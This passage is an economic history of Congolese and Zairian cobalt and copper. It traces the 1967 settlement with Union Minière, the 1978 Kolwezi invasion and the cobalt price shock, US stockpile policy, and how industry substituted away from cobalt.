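Union Minière, by contrast, still had metal to sell. It kept large stocks of ore and finished products outside Congo, on their way to refineries or customers. Its managers called these stocks the "pipeline". Van den Borre gives an estimate of 4 billion francs, or $80 million, for their value, while Time put the copper in them at $100 million to $150 million. These estimates equal roughly three to five months of the mines' sales. The Congolese government argued that the pipeline was part of the business it had nationalised. The company replied that nationalisation could not apply outside the country's borders, and it defended this point more stubbornly than any other,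 because the metal kept it in business and in touch with its customers.

Staffing was an even bigger problem for Mobutu. At the end of 1966 the company had about 2,030 European managers and specialists but only 240 Congolese. For decades it had given its African workers little more than primary schooling. It began to train Congolese managers in earnest only in 1959, and progress stalled in 1963 when it went back to hiring more Europeans. By one calculation, Gecomin needed at least 70 per cent of the foreign staff to keep the mines running.

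By 18 January, 980 employees had answered a letter asking whether they would work for Gecomin, and all had said no, although one of Mobutu's aides had predicted that they would do anything for money. Many were afraid. The security services had harassed or arrested 40 of the company's employees in September and October 1966, and state radio was calling the Belgian owners vampires. On 9 January Mobutu tried to stop the staff from leaving the country, but he backed down after Belgium protested.

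He looked abroad for other technicians and discussed handing the mines to a rival consortium, without success. Meanwhile the United States pressed for a compromise because it wanted Congo's copper and cobalt to keep flowing to the West and feared that disorder would help the Soviet Union. The Congolese government hired Theodore Sorensen, a former adviser to President Kennedy, as its lawyer. On 31 January it accepted that it owed Union Minière compensation.

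On 15 February 1967 the two sides agreed to a five-year contract. SGM, the affiliate that had always sold the metal, would also run the mines for Gecomin, recruit the foreign staff and arrange the refining. It would receive 4.5 per cent of sales, about $15 million a year, plus its expenses. Gecomin's board had to approve SGM's plans, and experts from Congo's central bank could inspect its records. The Congolese had refused to sign with Union Minière itself, or even to have its name mentioned in the talks. One Congolese businessman wired Mobutu that the deal had taken from Union Minière to give to SGM.

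Compensation was not agreed until July 1968, when a deal set it at 20.5 billion francs, part of it as a stake in Gecomin. One estimate had valued the company at 40 billion, about twice as much. In September 1969 a further agreement extended the technical cooperation to 25 years.

### Was control worth more than ownership?

The settlement is good evidence that, in early 1967, control of skills and sales mattered more than ownership of the mines. Mobutu had the ore, the pits and the local plants, but within seven weeks he had handed their management back to the same Belgian group. The group's fee of $15 million a year exceeded Union Minière's 1966 profit of 546 million francs (about $11 million). But 1966 was a poor year. In 1955 the company had made more than seven times as much.

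Refining seems to have mattered less than the other two. In 1961 the United States imported 4.9 million pounds of cobalt metal directly from Congo and 1.8 million from Belgium, so much of the metal was leaving Katanga in a form customers could use. A Congolese government with enough engineers and a sales office could have carried on a good part of its trade without the Belgian refineries. Today, by contrast, China refines most of Congo's cobalt.

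The Belgians' bargaining power was also limited, because their metal industry needed Congolese ore and Union Minière could not simply leave the mines idle until Mobutu gave in. Van den Borre also gives weight to American pressure and to the company's skilful use of earlier contracts and treaties. Without these factors, Congo might have held out longer or got better terms, but it would still have needed engineers.

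Ownership proved valuable when copper prices were high. In 1973 the state company made a profit of 81.3 million zaires, or about 8.1 billion Belgian francs, some fifteen times what Union Minière had earned in 1966. As the owner, it also bore the losses, and its finances deteriorated sharply when the copper price fell in 1974.

Belgian control of skilled work also weakened, but slowly. In January 1967, Africans made up 13 per cent of the men in the company's salaried posts. By December 1975 their share was 55 per cent, although more than a thousand foreigners still worked there.

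## The 1978 invasion of Shaba and the cobalt price shock

By the late 1970s Zaire had renamed its mining province, Katanga, as Shaba, and the state mining company, Gecomin, as Gécamines. Gécamines still employed about a thousand foreign managers and engineers. In May 1978 armed exiles captured Kolwezi, the centre of the country's cobalt mining, and by the end of the year half of the foreign staff had left. The open-market price of cobalt rose more than fivefold in seven months. But Zaire produced more cobalt in 1978 than in 1977, so lost output explains little of the price increase.

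### Two invasions

The attackers came from Angola both times. They belonged to the Congolese National Liberation Front (FNLC), led by Nathanaël Mbumba. The FNLC wanted to separate the province from Zaire, according to foreignlegion.info's *1978 Battle of Kolwezi*. The House Subcommittee on Mines and Mining's *Sub-Sahara Africa* (1980), written after American congressmen visited Kolwezi, identifies the invaders as former Katangan gendarmes, who had left the province when its secession failed in the 1960s.

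The first invasion began in March 1977 and lasted about 80 days. The rebels occupied the manganese town of Kisenge, but Moroccan troops stopped them before they reached Kolwezi. On 13 May 1978 a force of 3,000 to 4,000 fighters entered Kolwezi. The Zairian army tried to retake the town with an airborne operation, which failed and set off a massacre of foreign mine workers. French Foreign Legion paratroopers then dropped into the area, and Belgian paracommandos landed by air. *Strategic Materials* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives the reported number of foreign workers killed as 130.

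The same study says the rebels held Kolwezi for two weeks. The House subcommittee puts the invasion at six days, which fits better with an attack on 13 May and a French landing within the week. The longer figure may include time spent clearing the surrounding area.

The cobalt shock began in 1978, the year of the second invasion of Shaba. Some accounts date it to 1977. The two invasions are easy to confuse, and studies of the price often use 1977 as their starting year. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that the first invasion, in 1977, affected neither cobalt production nor prices. It did make Europeans harder to recruit.

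### Two prices

Zaire's producer price for cobalt averaged $5.58 a pound in 1977 and stood at $6.85 in February 1978. It reached $25 in early 1979, after five increases recorded in *Impact of Recent Cobalt Supply Situation on Magnetic Materials and Applications* (Chin, Betts and colleagues, 1979), a panel of cobalt users and one government specialist. Some estimates of the rise start from the 1977 price of about $5.50, and others from the $6.85 charged just before the crisis.

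The producer price averaged $11.53 in 1978. If it stayed at $6.85 until the end of June, it must have averaged about $16 in the second half of the year.

The spot price rose much faster, from a monthly average of about $8 a pound before the crisis, only a sixth above the producer price, to $45 seven months later. The table lists the two series separately, in dollars per pound.

| Period | Producer price | Spot price |
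|---|---|---|
| 1977, average | 5.58 | – |
| February 1978 | 6.85 | – |
| Before the crisis, monthly average | 6.85 | about 8 |
| October 1978, single quote | – | 47.50 |
| Seven months after the $8 average, monthly average | – | 45 |
| 1978, average | 11.53 | 24.52 |
| Early 1979, highest quotes | 25 | about 50 |
| Mid-1979 | 25 | about 40 |
| 1979, average | – | 32.83 |
| January 1980 | 25 | about 25 |

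Much of the confusion about the size of the shock comes from mixing producer prices with spot prices. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a rise from $6.85 in February, a producer price, to $47.50 in October, a spot price. That is a sevenfold increase, though the producer price rose less than fourfold and the monthly spot price less than sixfold. Shedd's long price table also switches from producer to spot prices in 1978, giving $5.62 for 1977 and $24.52 for 1978. The average producer price roughly doubled between those two years.

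A factory's average cost was somewhere between the contract price and the dealer price. In the spring of 1978 Zaire's sales agent limited customers to 70 per cent of their 1977 purchases. A magnet maker whose needs had since grown by 15 per cent could therefore get about 61 per cent of its cobalt on contract and had to buy the rest from dealers. At mid-1979 prices, its average cost would have been about $31 a pound.

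### How long the mines stopped

The rebels did little lasting damage to the mines. The worst interruption was at Kamoto, an underground mine whose pumps removed 2.5 million gallons of water a day. The fighting cut their power, and the mine could not hoist ore for 30 days. The open pits were back to half their normal rate within 15 days. Mining took 60 days to recover fully. The House Subcommittee on Mines and Mining put the cost to Gécamines and its staff at $49 million, plus $28 million in lost production.

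Cobalt output recovered sooner. Scott Sibley of the US Bureau of Mines, a member of the panel that Chin and colleagues reported on, wrote that it returned to its earlier level after the occupation, which lasted about two weeks. This can be reconciled with the 60 days because Zaire drew on its stocks of cobalt hydroxide, a half-processed material from its copper plants, in 1978. The refineries could turn the hydroxide into metal while some of the mines were still recovering.

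Gécamines' annual cobalt output rose from 10,200 tonnes in 1977 to 13,100 in 1978, the year of the invasion, and 15,000 in 1979. But its copper output dropped by about a sixth in 1978, according to the same subcommittee, and fell again the next year.

Output of cobalt, a by-product, grew while output of copper, the main product, shrank, because the company used up hydroxide and mined the ore richest in cobalt first. The cobalt content of its deposits averaged about 0.35 per cent but reached 3 per cent in places, so managers could raise cobalt output by choosing where to dig. This shortened the life of the underground mines, and some of the poorer ore left behind was lost for good.

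The increase also started from a low base. Gécamines had produced 17,500 tonnes of cobalt in 1974. Since then it had run short of trucks, fuel and spare parts, and its open pits near Kolwezi had fallen two years behind in removing the rock above the ore. Without the invasion, output in 1978 might have been somewhat higher. But even if Zaire had produced nothing for 60 days, the loss at its 1977 rate would have been about 1,700 tonnes. That is 7 per cent of the world total of about 24,000 tonnes implied by Sibley's estimate that Zaire made 55 per cent of the world's refined cobalt.

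### A market without slack

The surplus that had kept the price steady during the Katanga secession was gone by the spring of 1978. Airlines were ordering jets, and for the first time in about 15 years American manufacturers used more cobalt in heat-resistant alloys for engines than in magnets. Sibley put total American demand in 1978 at about 21 million pounds, about 15 per cent more than in 1977, while imports hardly changed.

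With a price elasticity of 0.1, the price formula implies that a 7 per cent loss of supply doubles the price, and that demand 15 per cent above supply quadruples it. This calculation cannot show exactly how much each factor contributed, but it suggests that the boom in demand could have raised the price more than the fighting did.

For two years, Zaire had sold more cobalt than it produced, running down the stocks of finished metal that might have filled the gap. It had left the hydroxide unrefined because it did not want to accumulate metal it could not sell in the weak market of the mid-1970s. Independent dealers met much of the extra demand until May 1978, when their stocks were also low and the rebels took Kolwezi.

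Transport was another worry. The Benguela railway, which had carried Katanga's metal through Angola in the 1960s, closed in 1975 during the Angolan civil war. The route to Zaire's own port of Matadi required two transfers between trains and barges and took 30 to 45 days. Most of the country's copper instead travelled 3,600 kilometres south to the South African port of East London.

### Washington stops selling

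The cobalt market had used the American government's stockpile as a reserve. From 1958 planners sized it for a three-year war. In 1973 the Nixon administration switched to a one-year war and cut the cobalt goal by 70 per cent, to about 11 million pounds, which left a large official surplus. The government kept selling cobalt, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment its sales reached 6 million to 9 million pounds a year, at times half of American consumption and a tenth of consumption outside the communist countries.

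At a sale on 17 June 1976, buyers paid between $5.06 and $5.41 a pound for cobalt. The highest bid was about a dollar above the main sales agent's price, according to NIOSH's *Mineral Indicators* (1976). Demand was thus already putting upward pressure on the producer price two years before Kolwezi fell.

Late in 1976 the Ford administration went back to planning for a three-year war and raised the cobalt stockpile goal to 85.4 million pounds. The stockpile held only 40.8 million, so the government had no surplus to sell and ended its sales. It had been one of the world's larger suppliers of cobalt, and now it needed 44.6 million pounds, more than two years of American demand. Traders knew that it might make a large purchase, though it made none until 1981.

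The reversal made sense as preparation for war. The Angolan conflict had just shown how easily shipments of central African metal could be delayed, and a stockpile sized for one year looked too small. But the timing was bad for industry, because Zaire, Zambia and the smaller producers were used to Washington supplying part of the market and had not expanded to replace it. The change did little harm in 1977, when demand was moderate, but a year later it removed a tenth of supply just as buyers needed more.

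The government could have sold cobalt from its stockpile again once the price rose sharply. It had done something similar with nickel in 1969, when strikes closed the largest Canadian mines. President Nixon released 10,000 tons from the stockpile at the end of that year, and American factories had all the nickel they needed by the end of January 1970. But the government sold no cobalt in 1978. The law reserved the stockpile for defence and essential civilian production in a national emergency, and manufacturers in those industries were getting their cobalt.

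That reading of the law was defensible, but it left the most effective remedy unused. At the earlier sales rate of 6 million pounds a year, the stockpile would have lasted more than six years. Even a modest release might have calmed buyers who feared they could not get cobalt at any price.

### Rationing and panic

Zaire announced the 70 per cent limit in April 1978, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. J. C. Betts of Hitachi Magnetics, an American magnet maker, dated it to May. Sibley also places it before the invasion. Customers already knew they could not get their usual quantity when they learned that rebels had captured the town where the cobalt came from.

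Manufacturers around the world reacted by buying whatever cobalt they could find. They built up their stocks in 1978 and began to draw them down the next year, so part of the shortage came from stockpiling. This was sensible for each firm, since an idle factory would have cost it far more than expensive cobalt.

Betts's own company, Hitachi Magnetics, had never kept more than a two-month supply of cobalt, and often had only enough for two weeks. Its monthly cobalt bill rose by about a million dollars. It passed the increase on to customers as fast as it could, added a surcharge for cobalt bought from dealers, and pressed customers to pay within 30 days. It also promised to fill magnet orders in full for customers who supplied their own cobalt.

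But Hitachi could always buy as much cobalt as it needed if it paid the asking price. Betts was surprised to find that much of the dealers' cobalt came in the same form and packaging as the main producer's. Either some contract customers were reselling their allotments or metal was passing from the producer to dealers. In either case, cobalt was available, but there wasn't enough of it at the contract price.

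The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic and Critical Nonfuel Minerals* (1983) similarly concluded that private inventories had been adequate, that no production line dependent on cobalt had shut down, and that manufacturers had not cut their output of equipment containing it. High cobalt prices could bankrupt a small magnet maker, but the office had estimated in a 1982 study of American cobalt policy that even a tenfold increase would cost the $3 trillion economy less than $2 billion.

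The boom and the lack of stockpile sales probably made the market fragile, and the capture of Kolwezi then frightened buyers all at once. An invasion of the same province in 1977 had not moved the price, when buyers had stocks and demand was moderate. The comparison is imperfect because the rebels did not reach Kolwezi that time. But the tight market by itself had lifted the spot price only a little above the producer price before the 1978 crisis.

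### Who set the price

Zaire chose to raise its contract price while buyers were frightened, and it could do so because it was a far larger producer than any competitor. *An Economic Model of the Cobalt Market*, a 1977 paper on the forecasts of the US Federal Preparedness Agency, put the state company's share at about three-fifths of world production. Government planners had even run a forecast in which the leading producer left the market altogether, but the company stayed and charged more.

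Zambia, usually the second-largest producer in the non-communist world, seems to have helped push the price up. Sibley wrote that high free-market prices encouraged it to raise its own, and that each market then pushed up prices in the other. Dealers could ask more when contract cobalt became more expensive, and producers could cite dealers' prices when announcing their next increase. Zaire also raised its price, and by early 1980 both countries were charging $25.

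Many buyers suspected a cartel. Betts reported that participants at an industry conference in spring 1979 accepted that a consortium like OPEC, the group of oil exporters, was regulating the price. The common $25 price is consistent with some coordination, but two neighbouring producers selling the same metal in a shortage could also have reached it by watching each other.

Zaire needed the money badly. At the end of 1978 it owed about $3.5 billion in long-term debt and was $1.3 billion behind on its payments. Copper prices had been low since late 1974, and inflation was close to 100 per cent. Cobalt brought in about half of the country's mineral earnings in 1979, slightly more than copper, although Gécamines produced 25 times as much copper as cobalt.

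The cobalt Gécamines produced in 1977 was worth about $125 million at the average producer price. Its 1979 output would have been worth about $830 million at $25 a pound. These are rough estimates, and actual revenue differed because the company did not sell all its output in the year it was produced and sold some at other prices. Still, the increase was many times the $77 million that the fighting had cost in damage and lost production.

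The high price helped solve part of the transport problem by making air freight affordable. Zambia flew its cobalt out, and in 1979 Gécamines sent 85 per cent of its exports by air from Lubumbashi, the provincial capital. Air freight cost about $1.50 a kilogram, ten times the usual rail rate. That was 68 cents a pound, a tenth of the old producer price but less than 3 per cent of the new one.

Zaire also planned to sell more of its metal without Belgian help. Its state marketing company, Sozacom, told the visiting congressmen that it would open a New York office in 1980 to sell directly to American users. With customers anxious for supply, Mobutu could be less accommodating than in 1967. But the company still needed foreign engineers, and it had rebuilt their number to only 750 by the end of 1979.

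### Was anyone withholding cobalt?

The fighting at Kolwezi disrupted supplies for cobalt users. The FNLC was trying to take Shaba from Mobutu, and there is no sign that it asked cobalt users for anything. Some Americans later alleged that Moscow had known of the attack in advance, but that would not show that the rebels meant to cut off the West's cobalt.

Zaire's rationing is harder to classify. It began when the company could not expand as fast as demand. The company raised output by 28 per cent and hired aeroplanes to deliver the cobalt, which a seller trying to create a shortage would not do. But in 1979 Zaire was still limiting sales to 70 per cent of their 1977 level, although output had reached 15,000 tonnes, almost half as much again as in 1977. That output would equal only 70 per cent of 1977 sales if Zaire had sold more than 21,000 tonnes in 1977, over twice what it produced that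 year. Zaire had been selling from inventory, but probably not on that scale.

Some of the metal must therefore have gone to other buyers or into stocks. The House Subcommittee on Mines and Mining learned that in 1979 Zaire sold 2,000 tonnes of cobalt, about 13 per cent of its output, to the Soviet Union, and reportedly another 200 tonnes to China. Both paid in US dollars. Limiting supplies to Western contract customers while selling elsewhere helped to support the price, whether or not Zaire intended it to. This comes close to withholding cobalt for profit, though the evidence does not show that anyone ordered it.

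There is no comparable evidence that anyone withheld cobalt to win a political concession. Zaire sold to both sides in the Cold War and did not make deliveries conditional on changes in American or European policy. The US government also refused to sell cobalt it held, but it was keeping the metal in case of war and wanted nothing from the firms that asked for it.

Mobutu received much foreign help in these years. France and Belgium sent soldiers, and about 100 of their officers stayed to retrain his army in Shaba. In August 1979 the International Monetary Fund granted a loan of about $150 million, with some $100 million set aside for imports by Gécamines and other companies. The danger to Europeans in Kolwezi and the risk to Western banks are enough to explain much of this help. The mines gave his creditors and allies another reason to keep him solvent, and he did not have to threaten to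 close them.

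## How cobalt users adapted after 1978

American factories used 20 million pounds of cobalt in 1978 but only 16 million in 1980, according to Joseph Stephens of NASA in *Cobalt, A Vital Element in the Aircraft Engine Industry* (1981). Makers of superalloys, the heat-resistant metals in jet engines, raised their use from 4 million to 7.2 million pounds, so all other users must have cut theirs from 16 million to 8.8 million, or by 45 per cent. The recession of 1980 accounts for some of that cut. The best evidence on how much higher prices contributed is a September 1982 study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

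### Measuring the savings

CBO calculated how much cobalt each industry used per unit of output in 1971–75. It assumed that this ratio would have held if cobalt had stayed cheap, multiplied it by the industry's output in 1976–80, and compared the result with actual use. At the old ratio, makers of magnets for electrical components would have used 5.33 million pounds a year. They used 4.14 million, so CBO attributed a 22 per cent cut to the higher price.

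It also estimated long-run price elasticities from statistics for the 1960s and 1970s. The last column of the table shows the result of the constant-elasticity formula for a price rise from $5.50 to $25 a pound, roughly the producer prices of 1977 and early 1979.

| Use | Projected use, 1976–80 (million lb a year) | Actual use | CBO's estimated cut | Long-run elasticity | Cut implied by the elasticity |
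|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 5.09 | 4.56 | 10% | −0.17 | 23% |
| Magnets | 5.33 | 4.14 | 22% | −0.41 | 46% |
| Machinery | 4.00 | 3.03 | 24% | −0.27 | 34% |
| Paints | 3.14 | 2.68 | 15% | −0.63 | 61% |
| Chemicals | 1.89 | 1.78 | 6% | −0.10 | 14% |
| Ceramics | 2.42 | 1.50 | 38% | −0.37 | 43% |
| All uses, including others | 22.20 | 18.03 | 19% | −0.32 | 38% |

For all uses together the sum is:

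(25 / 5.50)^(−0.32) ≈ 0.62

The formula implies that users would eventually buy about 38 per cent less cobalt, twice the cut that CBO measured. Inflation explains a little of the gap. If other prices rose by 30 per cent by the end of 1980, cobalt became only 3.5 times as expensive relative to them, and the formula gives a cut of 33 per cent. Users also needed time to adjust. CBO's one-year elasticity for magnets is −0.12, which implies a cut of 17 per cent after one year, compared with 46 per cent eventually.

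The averaging matters more than either of these. CBO compared 1976–80 with 1971–75, and the steep price rise began in mid-1978, halfway through the later period. (The study's summary gives the period for the 19 per cent as 1977–79, but its table covers 1976–80.) If users made all their savings after the price jumped, a five-year average of 19 per cent means that they saved about 38 per cent in the last two and a half years. They would have had to complete their long-run adjustment almost at once, which is hard to believe when engine makers were still testing alloys.

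Some of the 19 per cent probably had nothing to do with the invasion of Shaba. By Shedd's yearly figures, cobalt averaged about $3 a pound in 1971–75 and had reached $5.62 by 1977, so users already had some reason to economise. Paint makers were also moving from oil-based paints, which need cobalt to dry quickly, to water-based ones. CBO counted any such change as a response to price because it assumed nothing else would have altered the ratio.

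Neither the one-year nor the six-year price elasticity for engines was statistically significant at the 90 per cent level, so the data could not rule out that engine makers ignored the price altogether. The price had also moved by only cents in most of the years behind the estimates, so they are weak evidence of the effect of a fourfold rise.

CBO also calculated that the United States used a third less cobalt per dollar of real output in 1976–80 than in the previous five years. That figure is unreliable because it depends on a 50 per cent jump in average output between the two periods, far more than the economy grew.

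### Magnets, tools and scrap

Car radios were among the easiest products to change. Their loudspeakers used alnico, an alloy of aluminium, nickel, cobalt and iron. One common grade is 24 per cent cobalt. Ceramic magnets, also called ferrites, contain barium and iron but no cobalt, and are not much weaker for this purpose. *Cobalt Essential to High Performance Magnetics* (Baylis and Constantinides, 2012) reports that producing the same field at a distance of five millimetres takes 14.3 cubic centimetres of one alnico grade or 19.6 of a ceramic. A loudspeaker usually has room for the larger magnet. By 1980 virtually all car radios contained ceramic magnets, according to a Bureau of Mines survey that CBO cites.

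Users could adapt more easily because factories were already making ceramic magnets in quantity when alnico became expensive in 1978. Many loudspeaker makers had switched to ceramic magnets two decades earlier. CBO attributes the switch to cobalt price increases in the late 1950s, although in Shedd's series the price peaked in 1954–55 and was falling by 1957.

Toolmakers kept using cobalt but used less of it. Cemented-carbide drill bits and cutting edges are made of very hard grains, often tungsten carbide, held together by cobalt. The average cobalt content of these materials fell from about 10 per cent before 1977 to about 7 per cent by 1981. In 1977 manufacturers also began developing cobalt-free tool steels, but these were not yet on the market when CBO reported.

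The largest percentage cut was in ceramics, where cobalt goes into pigments and enamels. CBO does not explain how potters and glassmakers managed it. Chemical companies, which used cobalt as a catalyst, hardly cut back, though some were looking for ways to recover the metal after use.

Recycling grew quickly from a low base. Scrap provided an average of 2.4 per cent of American cobalt consumption from 1960 to 1976, 5.1 per cent in 1978 and 6.9 per cent in 1980. By weight, it rose from about 330,000 pounds a year to 1.18 million. Nearly all of this increase came by 1979; the percentage rose again in 1980 mainly because total consumption fell. All these figures are too low because reporting was incomplete. CBO thought 10 to 20 per cent might be achievable, and by 1995 scrap provided about 22 per cent of reported consumption.

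### Why jet engines were slow

A military jet engine cost $3 million to $4 million in 1982 and contained about 900 pounds of cobalt. At $25 a pound, the cobalt cost $22,500. Even at $100 a pound, it would have been at most 3 per cent of the engine's price, too little to justify risking a weaker part.

Engine makers could still waste less cobalt. In October 1978, with the producer price at $18, Aviation Week (1978) reported from Evendale, Ohio, on "near-net-shape" methods, in which workers forge or cast a part close to its final shape so that they cut away less of the expensive metal. *Manufacturing developments to reduce strategic materials usage* describes these methods along with the recycling of machining scrap and the repair of worn parts. It adds that they made parts cheaper, so they would probably have been worth adopting even without the cobalt shock.

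Changing the alloy took much longer. Some firms rediscovered older alloys with little or no cobalt, but even these needed extensive tests, and engine makers did not finish introducing them until 1981. Newly developed alloys only began to reach the market in 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1985 that industry could adopt few of the technical alternatives for strategic metals immediately after supplies failed.

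Stephens wrote that nobody had established how much cobalt the complex nickel alloys in modern engines needed, because most research had used simpler alloys. This gap in knowledge was part of the difficulty, and in 1980 NASA started a programme to fill it. Its researchers and their partners in industry and universities took four nickel alloys and planned to replace the cobalt with nickel in steps until none was left. One of the four was Waspaloy, a turbine-disk alloy that accounted for more of the cobalt used in commercial aircraft engines than any other alloy.

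In early tests of Waspaloy at 730°C, samples with more cobalt lasted longer before breaking and stretched more slowly under load. To use less cobalt, engineers therefore had to recover that strength another way or show that a particular part could do without it. NASA was still testing a reduced-cobalt alloy in 1993, fifteen years after the shock, when *Evaluation of mechanical properties of a low-cobalt wrought superalloy* appeared.

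### From cobalt to neodymium

Ceramic magnets are too bulky for products that have to be small and light. In the 1970s the best magnets for such products were samarium-cobalt. One main type is about 65 per cent cobalt and 35 per cent samarium, a rare earth. Neodymium-iron-boron magnets replaced samarium-cobalt in most uses. According to InTeGrate's *Cobalt* (2014), an American teaching unit, the rise in cobalt's price led engineers at General Motors and Sumitomo Special Metals to invent the neodymium-iron-boron magnet.

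The cobalt shock does not fully explain the development of neodymium magnets. Masato Sagawa in Japan found the combination of neodymium, iron and boron in 1978 after a search, according to ASM International (2023), so he must have begun before cobalt reached $25. He and John Croat, who developed the magnet independently, both chose iron because it was more abundant than cobalt and more strongly magnetic, and they would have had those reasons to try it without the war in Zaire.

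The shock did improve the new magnet's prospects. *Permanent magnets including undulators and wigglers* (2011) describes how the crisis led magnet suppliers to look for materials with less cobalt, and notes that neodymium is ten times as common as samarium. Sagawa applied for a patent in August 1982, and mass production began three years later. His magnet's maximum energy product, the usual measure of a magnet's strength, was 320 kilojoules per cubic metre, compared with 240 for samarium-cobalt at the time. A stronger magnet made from cheaper ingredients would have won many customers at any cobalt price, but recent rationing gave makers of small motors an extra reason to switch.

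Sintered neodymium magnets contain at most 3 per cent cobalt but about 32 per cent rare earths. Samarium-cobalt magnets had contained a similar proportion of rare earths, so customers who switched to neodymium greatly reduced their dependence on cobalt but still depended on rare earths. As neodymium magnets spread into products that had never used samarium-cobalt, manufacturers came to need far more rare earths, and China later restricted their export.

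Magnet makers still use some cobalt. They add a little to neodymium magnets meant for hot environments, because it raises the temperature at which the magnets lose their magnetism. Cobalt-rich magnets also remain the best choice at very high temperatures. Still, all magnetic materials together accounted for only about 7 per cent of the world's cobalt use in 2012, according to Baylis and Constantinides, whereas magnets had accounted for 23 per cent of American use in 1976–80.

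### What a complete cut-off might have cost

In 1978 and 1979, cobalt users adapted while Zaire's output was rising. CBO used models from two government departments to estimate what would happen if that output collapsed.

The Interior Department's minerals policy office considered a scenario in which cobalt supply from both Zaire and Zambia fell severely short in 1985–86. In this scenario, American consumption fell by 20 per cent in the first year and 35 per cent in the second, mostly through substitution. The costs in those years were about $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion. The discounted total for 1985–90 was $1.8 billion, or $1.1 billion if the government released cobalt from its stockpile. The office's panel of experts gave such a long and complete stoppage almost no chance, but put the chance of some significant shortfall in Zaire during the 1980s above 30 per cent. The probability-weighted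 average cost across all the scenarios was $540 million.

The Commerce Department modelled a 75 per cent cut in the output of both countries in 1985. In the model, American consumption fell by 23 per cent while spending on cobalt rose from $350 million to about $3 billion. If both figures refer to the same metal, the price must have risen about elevenfold, which implies a price elasticity of demand of roughly 0.11. That is about a third of CBO's long-run figure, as expected in the first year of a crisis.

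Neither model showed much lost output. Nearly all the cost came from higher payments for cobalt and its substitutes, because users who could not do without cobalt outbid those who could. CBO accepted this conclusion, but the experience of 1978–79 only partly supports it, because cobalt was always available at some price in those years. The models assume that the market would still allocate cobalt this way if most of central Africa's supply were lost, but no one had seen it do so.

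### Stockpile or mines?

The two main proposals for protecting the US cobalt supply were to buy more for the national stockpile and to subsidise mines in Idaho and Missouri that could not compete with Zaire's. The government bought 5.2 million pounds for the stockpile in 1981, at $15 a pound. The Congressional Budget Office judged stockpiling the cheaper protection for wartime.

The stockpile was 43.4 million pounds short of its goal in 1982. Closing the gap at the producer price of $12.50 a pound would have cost $542.5 million. The mining companies, whose combined output could reach about 6 million pounds a year, wanted a guaranteed price of about $25 a pound for at least ten years. The government would have had to pay the $12.50 difference between the guaranteed and market prices, or $75 million a year. CBO estimated the ten-year cost at $673 million, discounted at 2 per cent.

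That larger sum would not have bought the government any cobalt. Factories would have bought and used the mines' output, and the known ore would have been nearly gone after ten or twelve years. CBO described American ore in the ground as a stockpile with a time lag, because a mine could open in three or four years if a war required it. It also expected subsidies to weaken the search for substitutes, which had protected users at no cost to the government.

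CBO was less sure that the stockpile needed to be so large. Direct military uses took about 2.9 million pounds in 1980, so the 42 million pounds already in store would have covered them for 14 years at that rate. A war would have raised military use, and the law also required the stockpile to supply essential civilian industry. There was also some doubt about whether cobalt bought more than 20 years earlier was pure enough for modern engines.

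The cobalt price soon made subsidizing the mines look even worse. Cobalt averaged $5.76 a pound on the spot market in 1983, and at that price a $25 guarantee would have cost the government $115 million for the year. The stockpile's recent purchases had also lost more than half their value, but that loss was limited to 5.2 million pounds, and the government still had the metal. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Minerals Yearbook*, the Anschutz company bought one candidate for a subsidy, the Madison mine in Missouri, in 1979. It tested the ore and completed a feasibility study, then postponed the project because of the cobalt price.

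### Zaire and Zambia try to hold the price

By 1983 cobalt cost about the same in dollars as before the invasion, and less after adjusting for inflation. Users had cut back, recyclers and mines had added supply, and the recession of the early 1980s had reduced demand further. Zaire and Zambia responded in March 1984 with a joint producer price, which the trade press reported as $11.70 a pound. They also sold less to independent dealers, whose cheap metal had been undermining their contracts.

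For nearly two years it worked. The average spot price rose to $10.44 in 1984 and $11.43 in 1985, about double its 1983 level. But each country could earn more by quietly undercutting the other, and in 1986 they fell into a price war. The Northern Miner's *Cobalt shows political clout* follows the price from about $11 at the start of the year down to $3.60 in early September. The two governments had by then stopped all sales and warned that stocks were low, and within days the price was back at $7. It dropped below $4 in November and ended the year above $6. (The article prints the year as 1985, but Shedd's average for 1985 rules that out, and the article also mentions that year's Libyan crisis, which was in 1986.)

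After that the partners had more success by aiming for a lower price. From late 1986 to mid-1990 they kept the price fairly steady, with yearly averages between $6.56 and $7.64. Zaire acted as the "swing producer", making most of the adjustments to match demand by cutting its output and running down its stocks. Zambia and the Canadian nickel companies received the same price without adjusting as much.

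Buyers' memories also limited what the two countries could charge. Roskill, a London consultancy quoted in the Northern Miner article, observed that even the brief price rise of early 1984 led Americans to discuss substitutes again. Most of that discussion stopped at $7 a pound.

### Congo's return

Users who had left cobalt did not return quickly when the price fell, and for a supplier this loss of customers is the most lasting harm from a price spike. The Cobalt Development Institute, an industry body, wrote in The Northern Miner's *Changes in the cobalt market* that demand recovered only in the early 1990s. The price had returned to its old level in 1983 and, after roughly doubling in 1984–85, stayed fairly close to the old level from 1986 to 1989. The elasticity formula, which treats price rises and falls alike, would therefore have predicted an earlier recovery. A radio maker who had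 redesigned a loudspeaker around a ceramic magnet had no reason to go back to alnico just because cobalt was cheap again.

Zaire lost its dominance in the 1990s, but mainly for reasons other than users' adaptation. Gécamines' output fell from almost 15,000 tonnes in 1986 to half that in 1992, according to The Northern Miner's *Cobalt dogged by supply problems*. Part of the Kamoto mine collapsed in 1990, and riots followed in 1991. Meanwhile, Russia began exporting cobalt to the West. Although users had learned to need less cobalt, the spot price still passed $30 at the end of 1991.

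High prices in the mid-1990s then encouraged new projects, including three Australian nickel-cobalt mines that should have made the market less dependent on central Africa. All three had trouble with their high-pressure acid process, and by the early 2000s cobalt had fallen to $6 or $7 a pound, too little to support many of the alternatives. Congo still had the richest ore, and its output recovered once investors returned to its mines. By 2015 it was again producing half of the world's mined cobalt.

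*The cobalt market revisited* (Campbell, 2019), which covers the 1970s to 2018, found that the market's adjustments had not significantly offset cobalt's status as a by-product, Congo's abundant low-cost supply, or the fact that cobalt often works better than its substitutes. Campbell expected more price spikes, each followed by another small adjustment. Electric car batteries were becoming the dominant use of cobalt, which he thought might make the market even more prone to crises.

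## The "Resource War": the claim that Moscow meant to deny minerals to the West

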